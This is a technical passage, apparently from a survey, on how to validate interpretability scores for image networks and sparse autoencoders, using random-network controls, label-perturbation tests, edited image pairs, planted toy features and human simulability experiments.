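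Some widely used measures fail negative controls. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (Wang and Wang, 2022) tested pixel flipping, which evaluates heatmaps of important pixels by masking pixels in order of their supposed importance and recording how fast the classifier's performance falls. On VGG-16, performance fell faster with a random order than with the order from Grad-CAM, a popular heatmap method, so the measure ranked random explanations above Grad-CAM's.

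The magnitude of the random weights matters when an untrained network is used as a control. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced each of a trained network's weight matrices with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. On several measures, the randomized network resembled the trained one more closely than the original network did before training. A network with matched random weights is therefore the stricter control.

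### Turning control scores into a p-value

One shuffle could score high or low by luck. Repeating it many times gives a null distribution, which is the range of scores to expect when the labels mean nothing. If *b* of *m* control scores are at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

*p* = (1 + *b*) / (1 + *m*).

The 1 in the numerator and denominator counts the real labelling, which is one of the possible arrangements. It also prevents a p-value of zero, which no finite number of shuffles could justify.

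Suppose "striped" has a score of 0.19 with the correct labels, and 19 shuffles give these scores:

−0.14, −0.11, −0.09, −0.08, −0.06, −0.05, −0.03, −0.02, −0.01, 0.00, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.06, 0.07, 0.09, 0.12, 0.15, 0.24.

Only one of the 19 label shuffles scored at least 0.19, so *p* = (1 + 1)/(19 + 1) = 0.10. Meaningless labels would do this well about one time in ten, which is too often to rule out luck. With 19 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 0.05, so the researcher should run more. If 30 of 999 shuffles reached 0.19, *p* would be (30 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.031.

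The number of pictures also limits how small the p-value can be. Four pictures can form two pairs in only three ways, so the p-value in the four-picture example can't be below 1/3, however large the gap is.

Shuffling patches individually can make the p-value far too small, because patches from the same photograph resemble one another. Researchers should shuffle whole photographs instead, keeping each photograph's patches together. Testing many concepts can also produce false positives. Among 148 meaningless concepts, about seven would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance.

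For untrained networks, each control score needs a new set of random weights, and reaching a p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 sets. This takes a lot of compute if each set also needs its own SAE. Researchers can use fewer if they assume that the scores are normally distributed, but a p-value from three or four runs then depends heavily on that assumption. A low p-value shows only that the score beats the control, not by how much. With enough images, even a trivial lead will produce a low p-value.

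### Testing the formula with wrong labels

Some errors can occur with any network because they come from the formula that compares a feature's activations across a set of images with the labels for a proposed concept. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) introduces two tests for such formulas. It fits 19 existing evaluation methods into one framework and tests 18 formulas.

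Their motivating example has six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A "pets" feature is active on the dogs and the cat, and the task is to find the label that best describes it. They define recall as the share of activating images that have the label, and precision as the share of labelled images that activate the feature. They compute IoU as in Network Dissection, but count images instead of pixels.

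| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/2 = 1 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Cat | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1/1 = 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| Pet | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 |
| Animal | 3/3 = 1 | 3/6 = 0.5 | 3/6 = 0.5 |

Recall gives "animal" the same perfect score as "pet", because all the active images show animals. Precision gives "pet", "dog" and "cat" the same score. Only IoU scores "pet", the correct label, above all the others. In a very common kind of evaluation, people look at a feature's top-activating images and say whether a phrase fits them. This measures recall, so a phrase that is far too general can get a perfect score.

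The missing-labels test applies the same idea to any measure:

1. Take a feature and the labels for its correct concept, and compute the score.
2. Remove each positive label with a probability of one half, which makes the concept too specific.
3. Recompute the score, and average the change over the random removals.
4. Count a success if the score has fallen by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.
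5. Repeat for the other features, and report the percentage of successes.

The extra-labels test instead makes the concept too general. It keeps all the positive labels and adds new ones to randomly chosen images until the number of positive labels has about doubled.

Suppose 10 of 10,000 pictures are striped, and a feature has an activation of 1 on those ten and 0 elsewhere. Removing five of the ten "striped" labels lowers recall and IoU to 0.5 but leaves precision at 1. The average activation is still 1 for the pictures labelled "striped" and rises to only 5/9,995, or about 0.0005, for the rest, so the difference between the averages falls negligibly, from 1 to 0.9995. Adding ten false labels to the original ten instead lowers precision and IoU to 0.5 but leaves recall at 1.

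Oikarinen and colleagues ran both tests on simulated features that match a concept perfectly and on real units and probes from image and language models. A measure passes if its success rate is above 90% every time. The table gives average success rates on the real features.

| Measure | What it compares | Missing labels | Extra labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Activations and labels across images | 99% | 100% | Pass |
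| Cosine | The list of activations and the list of labels | 99% | 99% | Pass |
| AUPRC | Precision and recall over all thresholds | 96% | 99% | Pass |
| F1-score | Precision and recall, averaged so that both must be high | 94% | 100% | Pass |
| IoU | Active images and labelled images | 94% | 100% | Pass |
| Recall | Share of active images with the label | 99% | 0% | Fail |
| AUC | How well the labels predict which images are active | 95% | 59% | Fail |
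| Precision | Share of labelled images that are active | 46% | 100% | Fail |
| Inverse AUC | How well the activations predict the labels | 53% | 100% | Fail |
| Mean activation difference | Average activation with and without the label | 60% | 99% | Fail |
| Accuracy | Share of images where label and activity agree | 24% | 70% | Fail |

(The cosine here has one entry per image. It isn't the cosine between an image's activations and a concept vector.)

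Most of the failures involve rare concepts. When a concept appears in one image in a thousand, nearly all the images have neither the label nor the activation, so changing the labels barely affects the score. On simulated features active on more than 10% of images, every measure except recall passed the extra-labels test. Correlation also failed when Oikarinen and colleagues computed it from 25 top-activating images and 25 random ones, a common way to save money, because so many top-activating images make it behave like recall.

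The score in the striped-picture example, the gap between group averages, is the kind of mean difference that fails. The AUROC that Moayeri and colleagues used to detect attributes from cosines corresponds to the inverse AUC, which also fails. These measures can still be used to show that a vector separates two groups of pictures, but they are poor evidence that the label has the right scope.

The measures that passed are better for choosing between labels when the annotations are complete, but because they are sensitive to missing labels, they may penalise good features when the annotations are incomplete. For example, if annotators overlooked half the striped pictures in a dataset, a perfect stripe feature would have an IoU of only 0.5, but its mean activation difference would hardly change.

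In a further experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues used features whose correct concept they knew, such as last-layer classifier units, which each represent a category. They checked whether each measure scored correct descriptions above incorrect ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0. Correlation did best at 0.88, and recall scored 0.67. Precision scored 0.80, almost as high as IoU at 0.81, even though it had failed the missing-labels test. A measure that fails a label test therefore misses a particular kind of error, and how much this matters depends on which wrong descriptions are available to choose from. Oikarinen and colleagues describe their tests as necessary but not sufficient, and the fall in score they require, more than 0.001, is small.

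### SAEs with random networks or random parts

The best-known failures of negative controls concern SAEs for language models. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions with random weights. To score an SAE entry, they had another language model describe what activates it, then use the description to judge whether marked words in new passages activated it. In the largest model, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped across the layers. Scores were near chance in a separate control where the trained model received random noise in place of each word.

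A random network can produce understandable features because its input already has structure. Every occurrence of a word enters the network as the same list of numbers, and random weights don't erase that, so an SAE can find an entry for the word. Heap and colleagues note that the SAE may then be describing the random network correctly. An untrained image network similarly passes on differences in colour, so an SAE might find an entry for "red". A high score for that entry could correctly reflect that people understand it, but it wouldn't be evidence of what the network has learned.

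Other evidence is more favourable to SAEs. Heap and colleagues found a wider gap between trained and random versions of small Pythia models, and they cite earlier studies of a one-layer language model and of chess models in which training made a clear difference. They also measured how widely each entry's activation was spread over different words, though they call this measure preliminary. In later layers, entries from trained models covered a wider range of words, while those from random models tended to respond to only one or a few. The SAEs therefore found a difference in trained models that the standard scores did not reflect.

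Korznikov and colleagues used trained language models and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one version, they fixed the concept vectors at random values. In another, they trained the vectors but kept each one's cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or above. In a third, they randomised the encoder, which largely determines when each entry activates. On a score similar to the one Heap and colleagues used, the SAE with restricted vectors reached 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained SAE.

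That comparison is weaker than it looks, because a vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have learned a lot. It can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its start. Two random vectors in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Allowing this movement also raised the share of variance explained from 0.43 to 0.79. The SAE with a random encoder is a stricter control, and only about 30% of its entries scored above 0.7.

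The results for probing are harder to dismiss. The researchers detected each labelled concept using the best of 73,728 entries. Fully trained SAEs were right 72% of the time, and control SAEs with fixed random vectors were right 69% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. With so many entries, some will match a concept by chance. Most of the trained SAEs' lead over guessing is therefore weak evidence about their concept vectors, and the informative figure is their lead of three percentage points over the control.

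Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test with the best five entries per concept, in case concepts belong to groups of entries and testing single entries is unfair. Accuracy was 85% for the fully trained SAE and 80% for the best randomised version. In their significance tests, with three seeds per version, fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons and did significantly better at probing in 21 of 30. So trained SAEs usually beat the controls, but often by a small margin. They present this as a criticism of the evaluation methods, not as a verdict against SAEs.

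For image networks, they compared trained and random SAEs on CLIP, but only by looking at the pictures that activated each entry. Some trained entries showed clearer concepts in two of the four layers, and many in the other two were ambiguous. They report no scores, so the comparison doesn't show whether the scores used for image networks would fail the control as the language scores did.

### Why passing isn't enough

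Wang and Wang point out that an edge detector can produce convincing heatmaps without using the classifier at all. Replacing the classifier with an untrained network would reveal this, because the heatmaps would stay the same. A score that only measures image similarity is much harder to detect.

Suppose a score is the average DINOv2 similarity between a feature's top-activating images. It is repeatable because DINOv2 gives the same similarities every time. Shuffling the images reduces it to the average for unrelated pictures, which is close to zero. Random directions and untrained networks would probably select less similar pictures than trained features do, so their scores would be lower too. The label tests don't apply because the score uses no labels.

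It would still rank the mug feature higher than the stripes feature in the Monosemanticity Score example. Both would easily beat the controls, which only compare real features with meaningless ones. The controls can't show whether a score ranks two meaningful features correctly, which is what someone choosing between two networks or two SAEs needs to know.

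## Tests on images where the right answer is known

To check whether a score ranks two meaningful features correctly, researchers need a case where the right answer is known, and they usually construct one. They vary one concept while holding everything else fixed, work out how a correct score should respond, and then compute the score. They have introduced this variation in a classifier's training images, in pairs of test images, and directly in the activations.

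A failure on such a test is more informative than a pass. If a score gets a simple case wrong, there is little reason to trust it on photographs, where concepts overlap and backgrounds vary. A pass shows that the score can detect the kind of difference planted in the test images, and this result carries over to natural images only to the extent that they resemble the test images.

### Captions as a planted shortcut

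In an early experiment of this kind, Kim and colleagues wrote captions at the bottom of pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. In one version of the dataset, the captions were always correct. In the others, each caption had a fixed probability of being replaced by a random word. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes this probability as the chance that the caption disagrees with the picture. They trained four networks, each with a different amount of this noise. A network could learn to recognise the cab, read the word "cab", or do both.

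Researchers tested the networks on pictures without captions to find out whether they had relied on the object or the caption. A network that stayed accurate could recognise the object, while one whose accuracy fell had been relying on the word. The researchers compared this approximate answer with the TCAV score, which is the share of a category's pictures for which a small shift towards a concept raises the category's output. They learned one concept vector from pictures of the object and another from captions surrounded by shuffled pixels. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) reports that random vectors often have a TCAV score very close to 0.5, so a score means little unless it clearly differs from 0.5.

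TCAV scores closely matched the approximate answer. For cabs, the networks relied mainly on the object at every noise level, and the object's TCAV score was high. For cucumbers, accuracy on caption-free images and the object's TCAV score both rose as the captions became noisier. The textbook describes a reliable caption as a cue that a network will inevitably use, so without the caption-free images, an experimenter might have assumed that the cab networks relied on the caption and marked a correct score as wrong.

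Kim and colleagues used the same networks to test saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influence a decision. They showed maps to 50 people, who rated how important the object and the caption were to the network. The ratings identified the more important one 52% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. People were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

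However, accuracy without captions shows only that the object was enough for the network to classify the picture. A network that used both the object and the caption might also stay accurate. Pictures with conflicting cues, such as a cab captioned "cucumber", would help to distinguish such a network from one that used only the object. TCAV measures how a concept affects the output, whereas most representation-quality scores measure how well a feature matches a concept. To test those scores, an experimenter has to change the concept in a picture and check whether the feature responds.

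### Matching SAE entries to labelled concepts

Klotz and colleagues built such a test for SAEs. They first find the entries that match each labelled concept, then edit pictures to see whether those entries respond. The first stage uses CUB, which has bird photographs labelled for 312 attributes, and COCO, which has everyday scenes labelled for 80 kinds of object. They count an entry as "on" if its activation is above zero, and compare it with each concept's labels using the F1-score.

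Sometimes no single entry fits a concept well. Suppose six birds out of 100 have striped bellies. Entry A is on for four of the six, entry B is on for the other two, and neither is on for any other bird. Entry C is on for all six but also for two plain birds. C has the highest F1-score (0.86, compared with 0.80 for A and 0.50 for B), but A and B together match the labels perfectly.

To find such groups, Klotz and colleagues introduce Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit (FBMP):

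1. Choose the entry that best fits the labels. Their preferred measure is a version of the F1-score that penalises false alarms more heavily than misses, which gives A 0.91 and C 0.79.
2. Set aside the labelled pictures that this entry covers, and choose the entry that best fits the rest. Here that is B.
3. Count the group as on whenever at least one of its entries is on.
4. Stop when another entry would not improve the group's F1-score, or when the group has three entries.

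(The paper's printed formula for the final score requires every entry to be on, but its algorithm and text make clear that one is enough.)

This rule repairs a split only when each entry covers some of the striped bellies. It doesn't work when one entry represents stripes and another represents bellies, although Klotz and colleagues use that example to motivate the method. A group of those two entries would be on for every striped wing and every plain belly.

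The MATCHScore is the average F1-score over all concepts. A larger dictionary is more likely to match concepts by chance, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size when they compare dictionaries.

Even a good match can be misleading. In one SAE, the four top-activating images for the entry that best matched "sports ball" were all tennis pictures, and one of them had no visible ball. The entry may represent tennis in general. Testing it on a photograph of a tennis match with the ball removed would help to show whether it responds to tennis or to the ball.

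### Pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute

Klotz and colleagues made such pairs with Flux2, an image-editing model. For synCUB, they gave it a photograph of a bird and a second photograph that showed the desired attribute, such as a spotted breast. They told it to change only that attribute and keep the bird, its pose and the background. The set has 2,933 pairs covering 43 attributes. For synCOCO, they had the model remove every instance of one kind of object from a scene. They didn't add objects, because a car in place of a removed table would look absurd. This set has 2,534 pairs covering 79 kinds of object.

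The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score, or TAPAScore, measures whether the matched entries respond in the right direction. Let *z*ᵢ be 1 if entry *i* is on before the edit and 0 if it is off, and let *ẑ*ᵢ be the same after the edit. For the entries matched to a concept, the response to one edit is

*δ* = max *ẑ*ᵢ − max *z*ᵢ.

This is 1 if the group switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 if it stays the same. Averaging over all pairs gives Δ(added) for the attribute that the edit adds and Δ(removed) for the one it removes. Then

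TAPAScore = Δ(added) − Δ(removed).

The best possible score is 2 on synCUB but 1 on synCOCO, because nothing is added in synCOCO and the first term is zero. Scores on the two sets therefore aren't directly comparable.

The table shows made-up activations for one pair, in which the edit changes a plain belly to a striped one. For simplicity, each concept has a single matched entry.

| Entry matched to | Selective SAE | Unselective SAE | Leaky SAE |
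|---|---|---|---|
| Striped belly (added) | 0 → 2.1 | 1.4 → 1.9 | 0 → 2.1 |
| Plain belly (removed) | 1.6 → 0 | 1.2 → 0.7 | 1.6 → 0 |
| Yellow bill (unchanged) | 0.8 → 0.9 | 0.6 → 0.6 | 0.8 → 0 |
| **TAPAScore for this pair** | **1 − (−1) = 2** | **0 − 0 = 0** | **1 − (−1) = 2** |

In the unselective SAE, both belly entries are on before and after the edit, as they would be if they responded to any bird. Their activations move in the right direction, but this doesn't affect the score, which depends only on whether an entry is on. Klotz and colleagues chose this deliberately because they regard an entry that represents different concepts at different strengths as insufficiently disentangled.

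The leaky SAE gets the maximum score even though its entry for a yellow bill switched off while the bill stayed the same. To detect this, Klotz and colleagues calculate a separate measure, Δstay, the share of cases in which the entries for an untouched attribute switch on or off. It averaged 0.12 on synCOCO and 0.21 on synCUB. They call these values low, but 0.21 means that about one in five groups changed when it shouldn't have. Random changes of this kind shouldn't raise the TAPAScore much, because switching on and switching off cancel out in the average. But they suggest that either the entries or the edits are less precise than the score alone implies.

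### Trained and untrained SAEs

Klotz and colleagues checked their two measures and three existing ones on trained SAEs, an untrained TopK SAE and random activations, all with CLIP.

| Measure | What it is based on | Response to the controls |
|---|---|---|
| MATCHScore | Fit between entries and labels | Clearly lower for both |
| TAPAScore | Response of matched entries to edits | Near zero for both |
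| Monosemanticity Score | Similarity of the pictures that activate an entry | Little change on either dataset |
| Feature Monosemanticity Score | A predictor that relates entries to labels | Little change on CUB, but a drop on COCO |
| CKNNA | Whether pictures keep the same nearest neighbours | Higher for the untrained SAE than for trained ones |

Only MATCHScore and TAPAScore passed on both datasets. The Monosemanticity Score's failure fits the earlier evidence that sparsity raises the score, since an untrained TopK SAE is as sparse as a trained one. But the comparison averages the score over all entries, and Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that the score was not meant for rating a whole SAE. CKNNA's failure may be similarly excusable, because a random layer can preserve neighbours quite well.

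### Larger dictionaries

The pairs also showed that larger dictionaries can fit the labels better but respond less reliably when the attribute changes, which matching alone would have missed. Klotz and colleagues trained four types of SAE with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 entries. For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's representations of birds, the MATCHScore (minus the untrained baseline) rose until the dictionary had 2,048 entries, while the TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. On COCO, matching improved with size for all four types before levelling off, but the TAPAScore eventually declined for three of them. The exception was the Matryoshka SAE, which learns a series of nested dictionaries and did best with 2,048 entries.

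Klotz and colleagues conclude that overcomplete dictionaries, which have more entries than the representation has numbers, can reduce interpretability, and they recommend moderate sizes. The evidence is mixed. With DINOv2, interpretability declined much less as dictionaries grew, and the Matryoshka SAE had its highest TAPAScores on birds at the largest sizes. Overfitting may explain some of the decline on CUB, which has only about 6,000 training photographs. For two of the SAE types, reconstruction of new bird pictures got worse as the dictionary grew. Overfitting is less likely to explain the decline on COCO, where reconstruction kept improving.

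An SAE with a high MATCHScore doesn't necessarily have a high TAPAScore. The two scores were positively correlated across SAEs on the bird pictures. On COCO, the correlation was near zero with FBMP and negative when each concept had a single entry.

### Planting the answer in the activations

Researchers can construct activations directly instead of computing them from images. They then control exactly what each activation encodes, so they can test whether a score ranks the better of two meaningful representations above the other.

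Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues built a pure and an impure representation of five related concepts. In the pure one, each number is between 0.95 and 1 if its concept is present and between 0 and 0.05 if it is absent. The impure one divides each of these ranges into 16 narrower bands, one for every combination of the other four concepts, so each number shows which of the five concepts are present. With only two concepts, for example, a "striped" value between 0.95 and 0.975 might mean "striped but not spotted", and a higher one "striped and spotted".

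Three common measures of disentanglement gave the pure and impure versions practically the same score, and a fourth gave them 99.99% and 99.50%. The researchers' own oracle impurity score rose from 4.7% for the pure version to 22.6% for the impure one. The results are damaging for the four common measures because the two versions differ in content about as much as they could. The oracle impurity score's success is less impressive because it uses a small network that can learn to read narrow bands, and it isn't clear that real classifiers contain information hidden in this way.

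Toy models of superposition are closer to what researchers believe happens in real networks. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) trained small networks to compress 64 known features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons and then reconstruct them. Each feature was active 10% of the time, so features could share neurons without interfering with each other too often. The weights show exactly which features each neuron carries.

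The researchers trained two networks of each size from different random starting points. Almost every neuron had a correlation below 0.5 with its closest counterpart in the other network, even when they compared only the features that both networks represented. The networks had mixed the same features in different ways. Mixing lowers a neuron's correlation with each feature it carries. If a neuron carries three uncorrelated features in equal amounts, its correlation with each is 1/√3, or about 0.58. Mixing would also lower any score that compares single units with concepts.

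Measures that compare whole representations have the same problem. One of the most common, centred kernel alignment (CKA), lists the dot products between all pairs of pictures in each network and measures how well the two lists agree. Suppose two networks each store four features in two units, and each of four pictures shows one feature:

| Picture | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes | (1,0) | (1,0) |
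| Snow | (−1,0) | (0,1) |
| Wheels | (0,1) | (−1,0) |
| Leaves | (0,−1) | (0,−1) |

Both networks distinguish all four pictures perfectly, but their CKA is only 0.5, because stripes point in the opposite direction from snow in one network and from wheels in the other. Two other networks have a separate unit for each feature, except that the second doesn't respond to leaves. Their CKA is 0.90, even though they share only three features.

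Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, calculated how large this effect should be. If two networks pack the same *n* uncorrelated features into *m* units at random, and *m* is much smaller than *n*, their expected CKA is about *m*/*n*. With 1,000 features in 100 units, it is roughly 0.09, even though both networks represent the same features. The information may still be retained, because when *k* features are active at a time, recovering them takes on the order of *k* ln(*n*/*k*) units, which is 46 if ten features are active. Their simulations also reproduced the reversal in the four-picture example, with networks that shared only some features scoring higher than heavily compressed networks that shared all of them.

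If the way features are packed lowers the similarity, unpacking them with an SAE should raise it. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, SAEs trained without the true features recovered most of the lost similarity, as long as there were enough units. Longon and colleagues found a large increase in similarity with 16 and 32 neurons but a decrease with 8, perhaps because the two 8-neuron networks had few features in common.

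The evidence from real image networks is weaker. Longon and colleagues compared pairs of networks trained from different starting points. SAEs increased the similarity at both tested layers of a vision transformer and at a late layer of ResNet50, but reduced it at a middle ResNet50 layer. They note that nobody can check the true features of these networks, so the SAEs may have created new similarities instead of revealing hidden ones. Using DINO and CLIP, Liu and colleagues found that SAE entries from one network usually predicted another network's activations better than the raw activations did. However, they had trained the SAEs partly to make that prediction, so some improvement was to be expected.

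These studies suggest that low similarity between raw activations is poor evidence that two networks represent different concepts. The predicted size of the effect depends on the assumption that networks pack their features independently. If training tends to give the same prominent features their own units, the effect will be smaller.

### Using planted features to test scores

Toy data can also show whether the usual ways of judging an SAE reflect what it has learned. Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Three common types of SAE explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. This was a hard case, since *k* ln(*n*/*k*) is about 101, slightly more than the number of dimensions, but a TopK SAE still recovered nearly all the features in one of the two versions of the data. Good reconstruction therefore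 doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the right features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, argue that most toy experiments are too small and unrealistic to be meaningful. Their data have correlated features, some of which form a hierarchy, as "dog" falls under "animal". They found that one type of sparse autoencoder (SAE) improved its reconstruction by exploiting the noise from overlapping features, without learning the features planted in the data.

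*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses a version with 16,384 features to test the scores. It trains SAEs on the planted data, measures how well each one recovers the true features, and checks whether a proposed score correlates with recovery. One measure of recovery pairs each learned vector with a planted direction and averages the cosine similarities. Another checks whether each entry is active at the same times as its best-matching planted feature.

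This is the closest thing so far to calibrating scores against known values, but it can't yet validate most scores for image classifiers. The data imitate the activations of language models and have no corresponding images, which the Monosemanticity Score and the C²-score both need for the judge model to compare.

### Artefacts, simple concepts and unused cues

Edited pictures may contain artefacts, such as a smudge where an object used to be, and an SAE entry could respond to the smudge. Klotz and colleagues trained a classifier to flag doubtful edits and then reviewed them by eye. For synCOCO, they looked at every pair they kept. They rejected 36% of the pairs that the classifier had passed, mostly because part of the object was still visible, so automatic checks alone would have left many bad edits in the set.

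They reviewed only the flagged pairs in synCUB. In a later blind check, they rejected 10.7% of a sample of unflagged pairs, which they take as a rough upper limit on the remaining errors. The true rate may be higher, because the blind check also rejected 20.7% of the flagged pairs it sampled, while the original review removed only about 8%. A placebo edit would be a useful control. The editing model would redraw part of the picture without changing any labelled attribute, and a good feature should stay the same.

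Planted concepts are also simpler than many natural ones. A score that works for striped bellies may fail on a concept that has no name or depends on how several objects are arranged. Designers try to narrow this gap by making the rest of the test more realistic. Klotz and colleagues edit real photographs because they consider earlier test pictures, collages of separate objects, too plain. *SynthSAEBench* adds correlations and hierarchy, also for realism, but neither approach covers concepts that nobody thought to plant.

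Finally, a network may not use the planted concept. Kim and colleagues' networks, for example, made little use of the captions on cabs. Test designers can check for this by removing the concept from the images and measuring accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues gave each category of simple shapes its own background colour in 75% of the training pictures. On pictures without the coloured backgrounds, the model still identified the shapes' attributes but was poor at identifying the category, which suggests that it had relied on the colour. Its impurity scores were also higher than those of a model trained without the colours, as expected if the scores work.

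The pairs in synCUB and synCOCO do not include such a check. They show that an SAE entry responds when a belly becomes striped, but not whether a classifier uses that entry to name the bird. As a next step, Klotz and colleagues propose changing the entries directly and observing a classifier's predictions.

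## Tests against human judgement

Edited pictures can show that a feature responds to striped bellies, but not whether a person who studied the feature would realise this. To test that, researchers show people pictures that illustrate a feature and ask them to predict how it will respond to new ones. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (2021) describes this kind of prediction, known as simulability, as a common way to make interpretability measurable. If a representation-quality score measures what people can understand, it should be high for features whose responses people predict well and low for the others.

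### The two-image task

Borowski and colleagues introduced the standard experiment in 2021, and Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used it to compare nine networks. Each trial has four steps:

1. The participant sees nine pictures that strongly activate a unit on one side of the screen, and nine that activate it least on the other.
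2. Two new pictures appear in the middle, one from each end of the unit's range.
3. The participant picks the one that fits better with the strongly activating set and rates their confidence from 1 to 3.
4. The screen shows whether the answer was right.

A unit's score is the share of correct answers, and guessing gives 50%. For a unit that responds to stripes, the strongly activating set might include a zebra and a striped shirt, while the other set might include blank skies and plain walls. The new pictures might be a striped sofa and a white plate. Participants don't need to know anything about neural networks.

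The choice of pictures makes the task easy. To prepare 20 trials for a unit, Zimmermann and colleagues took the 180 pictures in ImageNet's training set that activated it most strongly as references and the next 20 as new pictures, then did the same with the pictures that activated it most weakly. The training set has about 1.3 million pictures, so every picture in a trial is among the 0.02% that activate the unit most strongly or the 0.02% that activate it most weakly.

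### Nine networks and no gain from scale

Zimmermann and colleagues studied whether people understand a network's units better when the network is larger or trained on more images. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and the training sets ranged from one million to 400 million images. They tested 767 units and collected more than 130,000 responses through Mechanical Turk.

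People were right about 80% of the time for every network. None of the newer networks beat GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old at the time, and ConvNeXt and a vision transformer did worse. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85% and was unrelated to the human scores. People did better with photographs than with synthetic reference images, which a program generates to activate the unit as strongly as possible.

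The high scores depended on using extreme pictures. In a harder version of the test, run on two of the networks, the strongly activating new picture came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the top. Performance fell sharply, and was close to chance with synthetic references. A picture at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99% of pictures do, so people had learned what the unit responds to most but little about its behaviour in general.

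The units may respond to one concept at extreme activations and another at lower ones, which would make the harder version of the test unfair. Zimmermann and colleagues found that activations tapered off smoothly, without separate peaks. That makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because two concepts can produce overlapping ranges of activation.

The study was designed to detect differences of at least 10 percentage points, which the researchers considered large enough to matter in practice, so it could have missed a small benefit from scale. The comparison is also dated, since later studies have tested newer networks, looked at SAE entries instead of single units, and questioned the 50% baseline.

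### Programs that take the test

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with human participants would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Two later papers therefore replace the participants with a judge model.

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, propose the interpretability index. It is the average similarity between pairs of a feature's top-activating images:

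index = (2 / (*M*(*M* − 1))) Σ sim(*x*ⱼ, *x*ₖ), summed over all pairs with *j* < *k*.

The index uses five images per feature (*M* = 5). The printed formula divides by *M* and includes each image's match with itself, which changes the scale but not the ranking. The main similarity measure is LPIPS, which compares the activations that two pictures produce in an older network such as AlexNet. Like the Monosemanticity Score, the index gives higher scores to features whose pictures look alike as a whole. With the similarities from the earlier example, the stripes feature would score 0.27 and the mug feature 0.95.

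Klindt and colleagues checked their automated judge by comparing its choices on the two-image task with those of Zimmermann and colleagues' participants. The program finds each new picture's highest similarity to any of the nine strongly activating references and picks the picture with the higher value. In the early layers of ResNet50, the agreement reached an AUC of 0.71, where guessing gives 0.5. It was weaker in later layers, so Klindt and colleagues used only an early layer for the rest of their analysis of image networks.

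This comparison supports the index only indirectly, because it tests whether the program picks the same pictures as people, not whether people find features with a high index easier to predict. Klindt and colleagues prefer the index to the program's accuracy on the task because that accuracy is often near its maximum, where it can't distinguish good features from very good ones.

In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, turned the task itself into a score. Their judge is DreamSim, a similarity measure that its makers fine-tuned on human judgements. Let *s*(*q*, *E*) be the average similarity between a new picture *q* and a set of references *E*. With *E*⁺ as the strongly activating set and *E*⁻ as the weakly activating one, each new picture gets the value

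Δ(*q*) = *s*(*q*, *E*⁺) − *s*(*q*, *E*⁻).

If *q*⁺ is the correct choice and *q*⁻ the wrong one, the program's probability of being right is

*p* = σ((Δ(*q*⁺) − Δ(*q*⁻)) / *α*),

where σ turns any number into a probability and turns zero into 0.5. The Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) is the average of *p* over 20 trials. The researchers set *α* to 0.16 so that the scores would cover roughly the same range as the human ones. (The paper's formula multiplies by *α*. But DreamSim's similarities are cosines, so *p* could then never exceed 0.65, and the paper reports averages of 0.99. Dividing is probably what they did.)

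Suppose the striped sofa has an average similarity of 0.30 to the striped references and 0.20 to the others, while the white plate has 0.15 and 0.25. The differences Δ are then 0.10 and −0.10, so *p* = σ(0.20/0.16) = 0.78. For the mug feature, a new photograph of the mug might have a similarity of 0.95 to the mug references and 0.15 to the others. If the plate is again the wrong choice, *p* is above 0.99. A person would probably get both trials right, so the MIS may underrate features whose pictures share only one detail.

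### How well the score can agree with people

Across the units from the 2023 study, the MIS had a correlation of 0.80 with the human scores. That is close to the highest correlation the data allow, because each human score is itself uncertain. About 30 people responded to each unit. If the true rate of correct answers is 80%, the average of 30 responses has a standard deviation of about 0.07. Suppose the true rates vary between units with a standard deviation of 0.10. Even a score that matched every true rate exactly would then have a correlation of only

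0.10 / √(0.10² + 0.07²) = 0.82

with the measured ones. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated the same ceiling, 0.82, by simulation. With 120 responses per unit, the ceiling in this example would rise to 0.94. Anyone who reports a correlation with human data should report the ceiling too, since 0.80 would be mediocre if the ceiling were 0.99.

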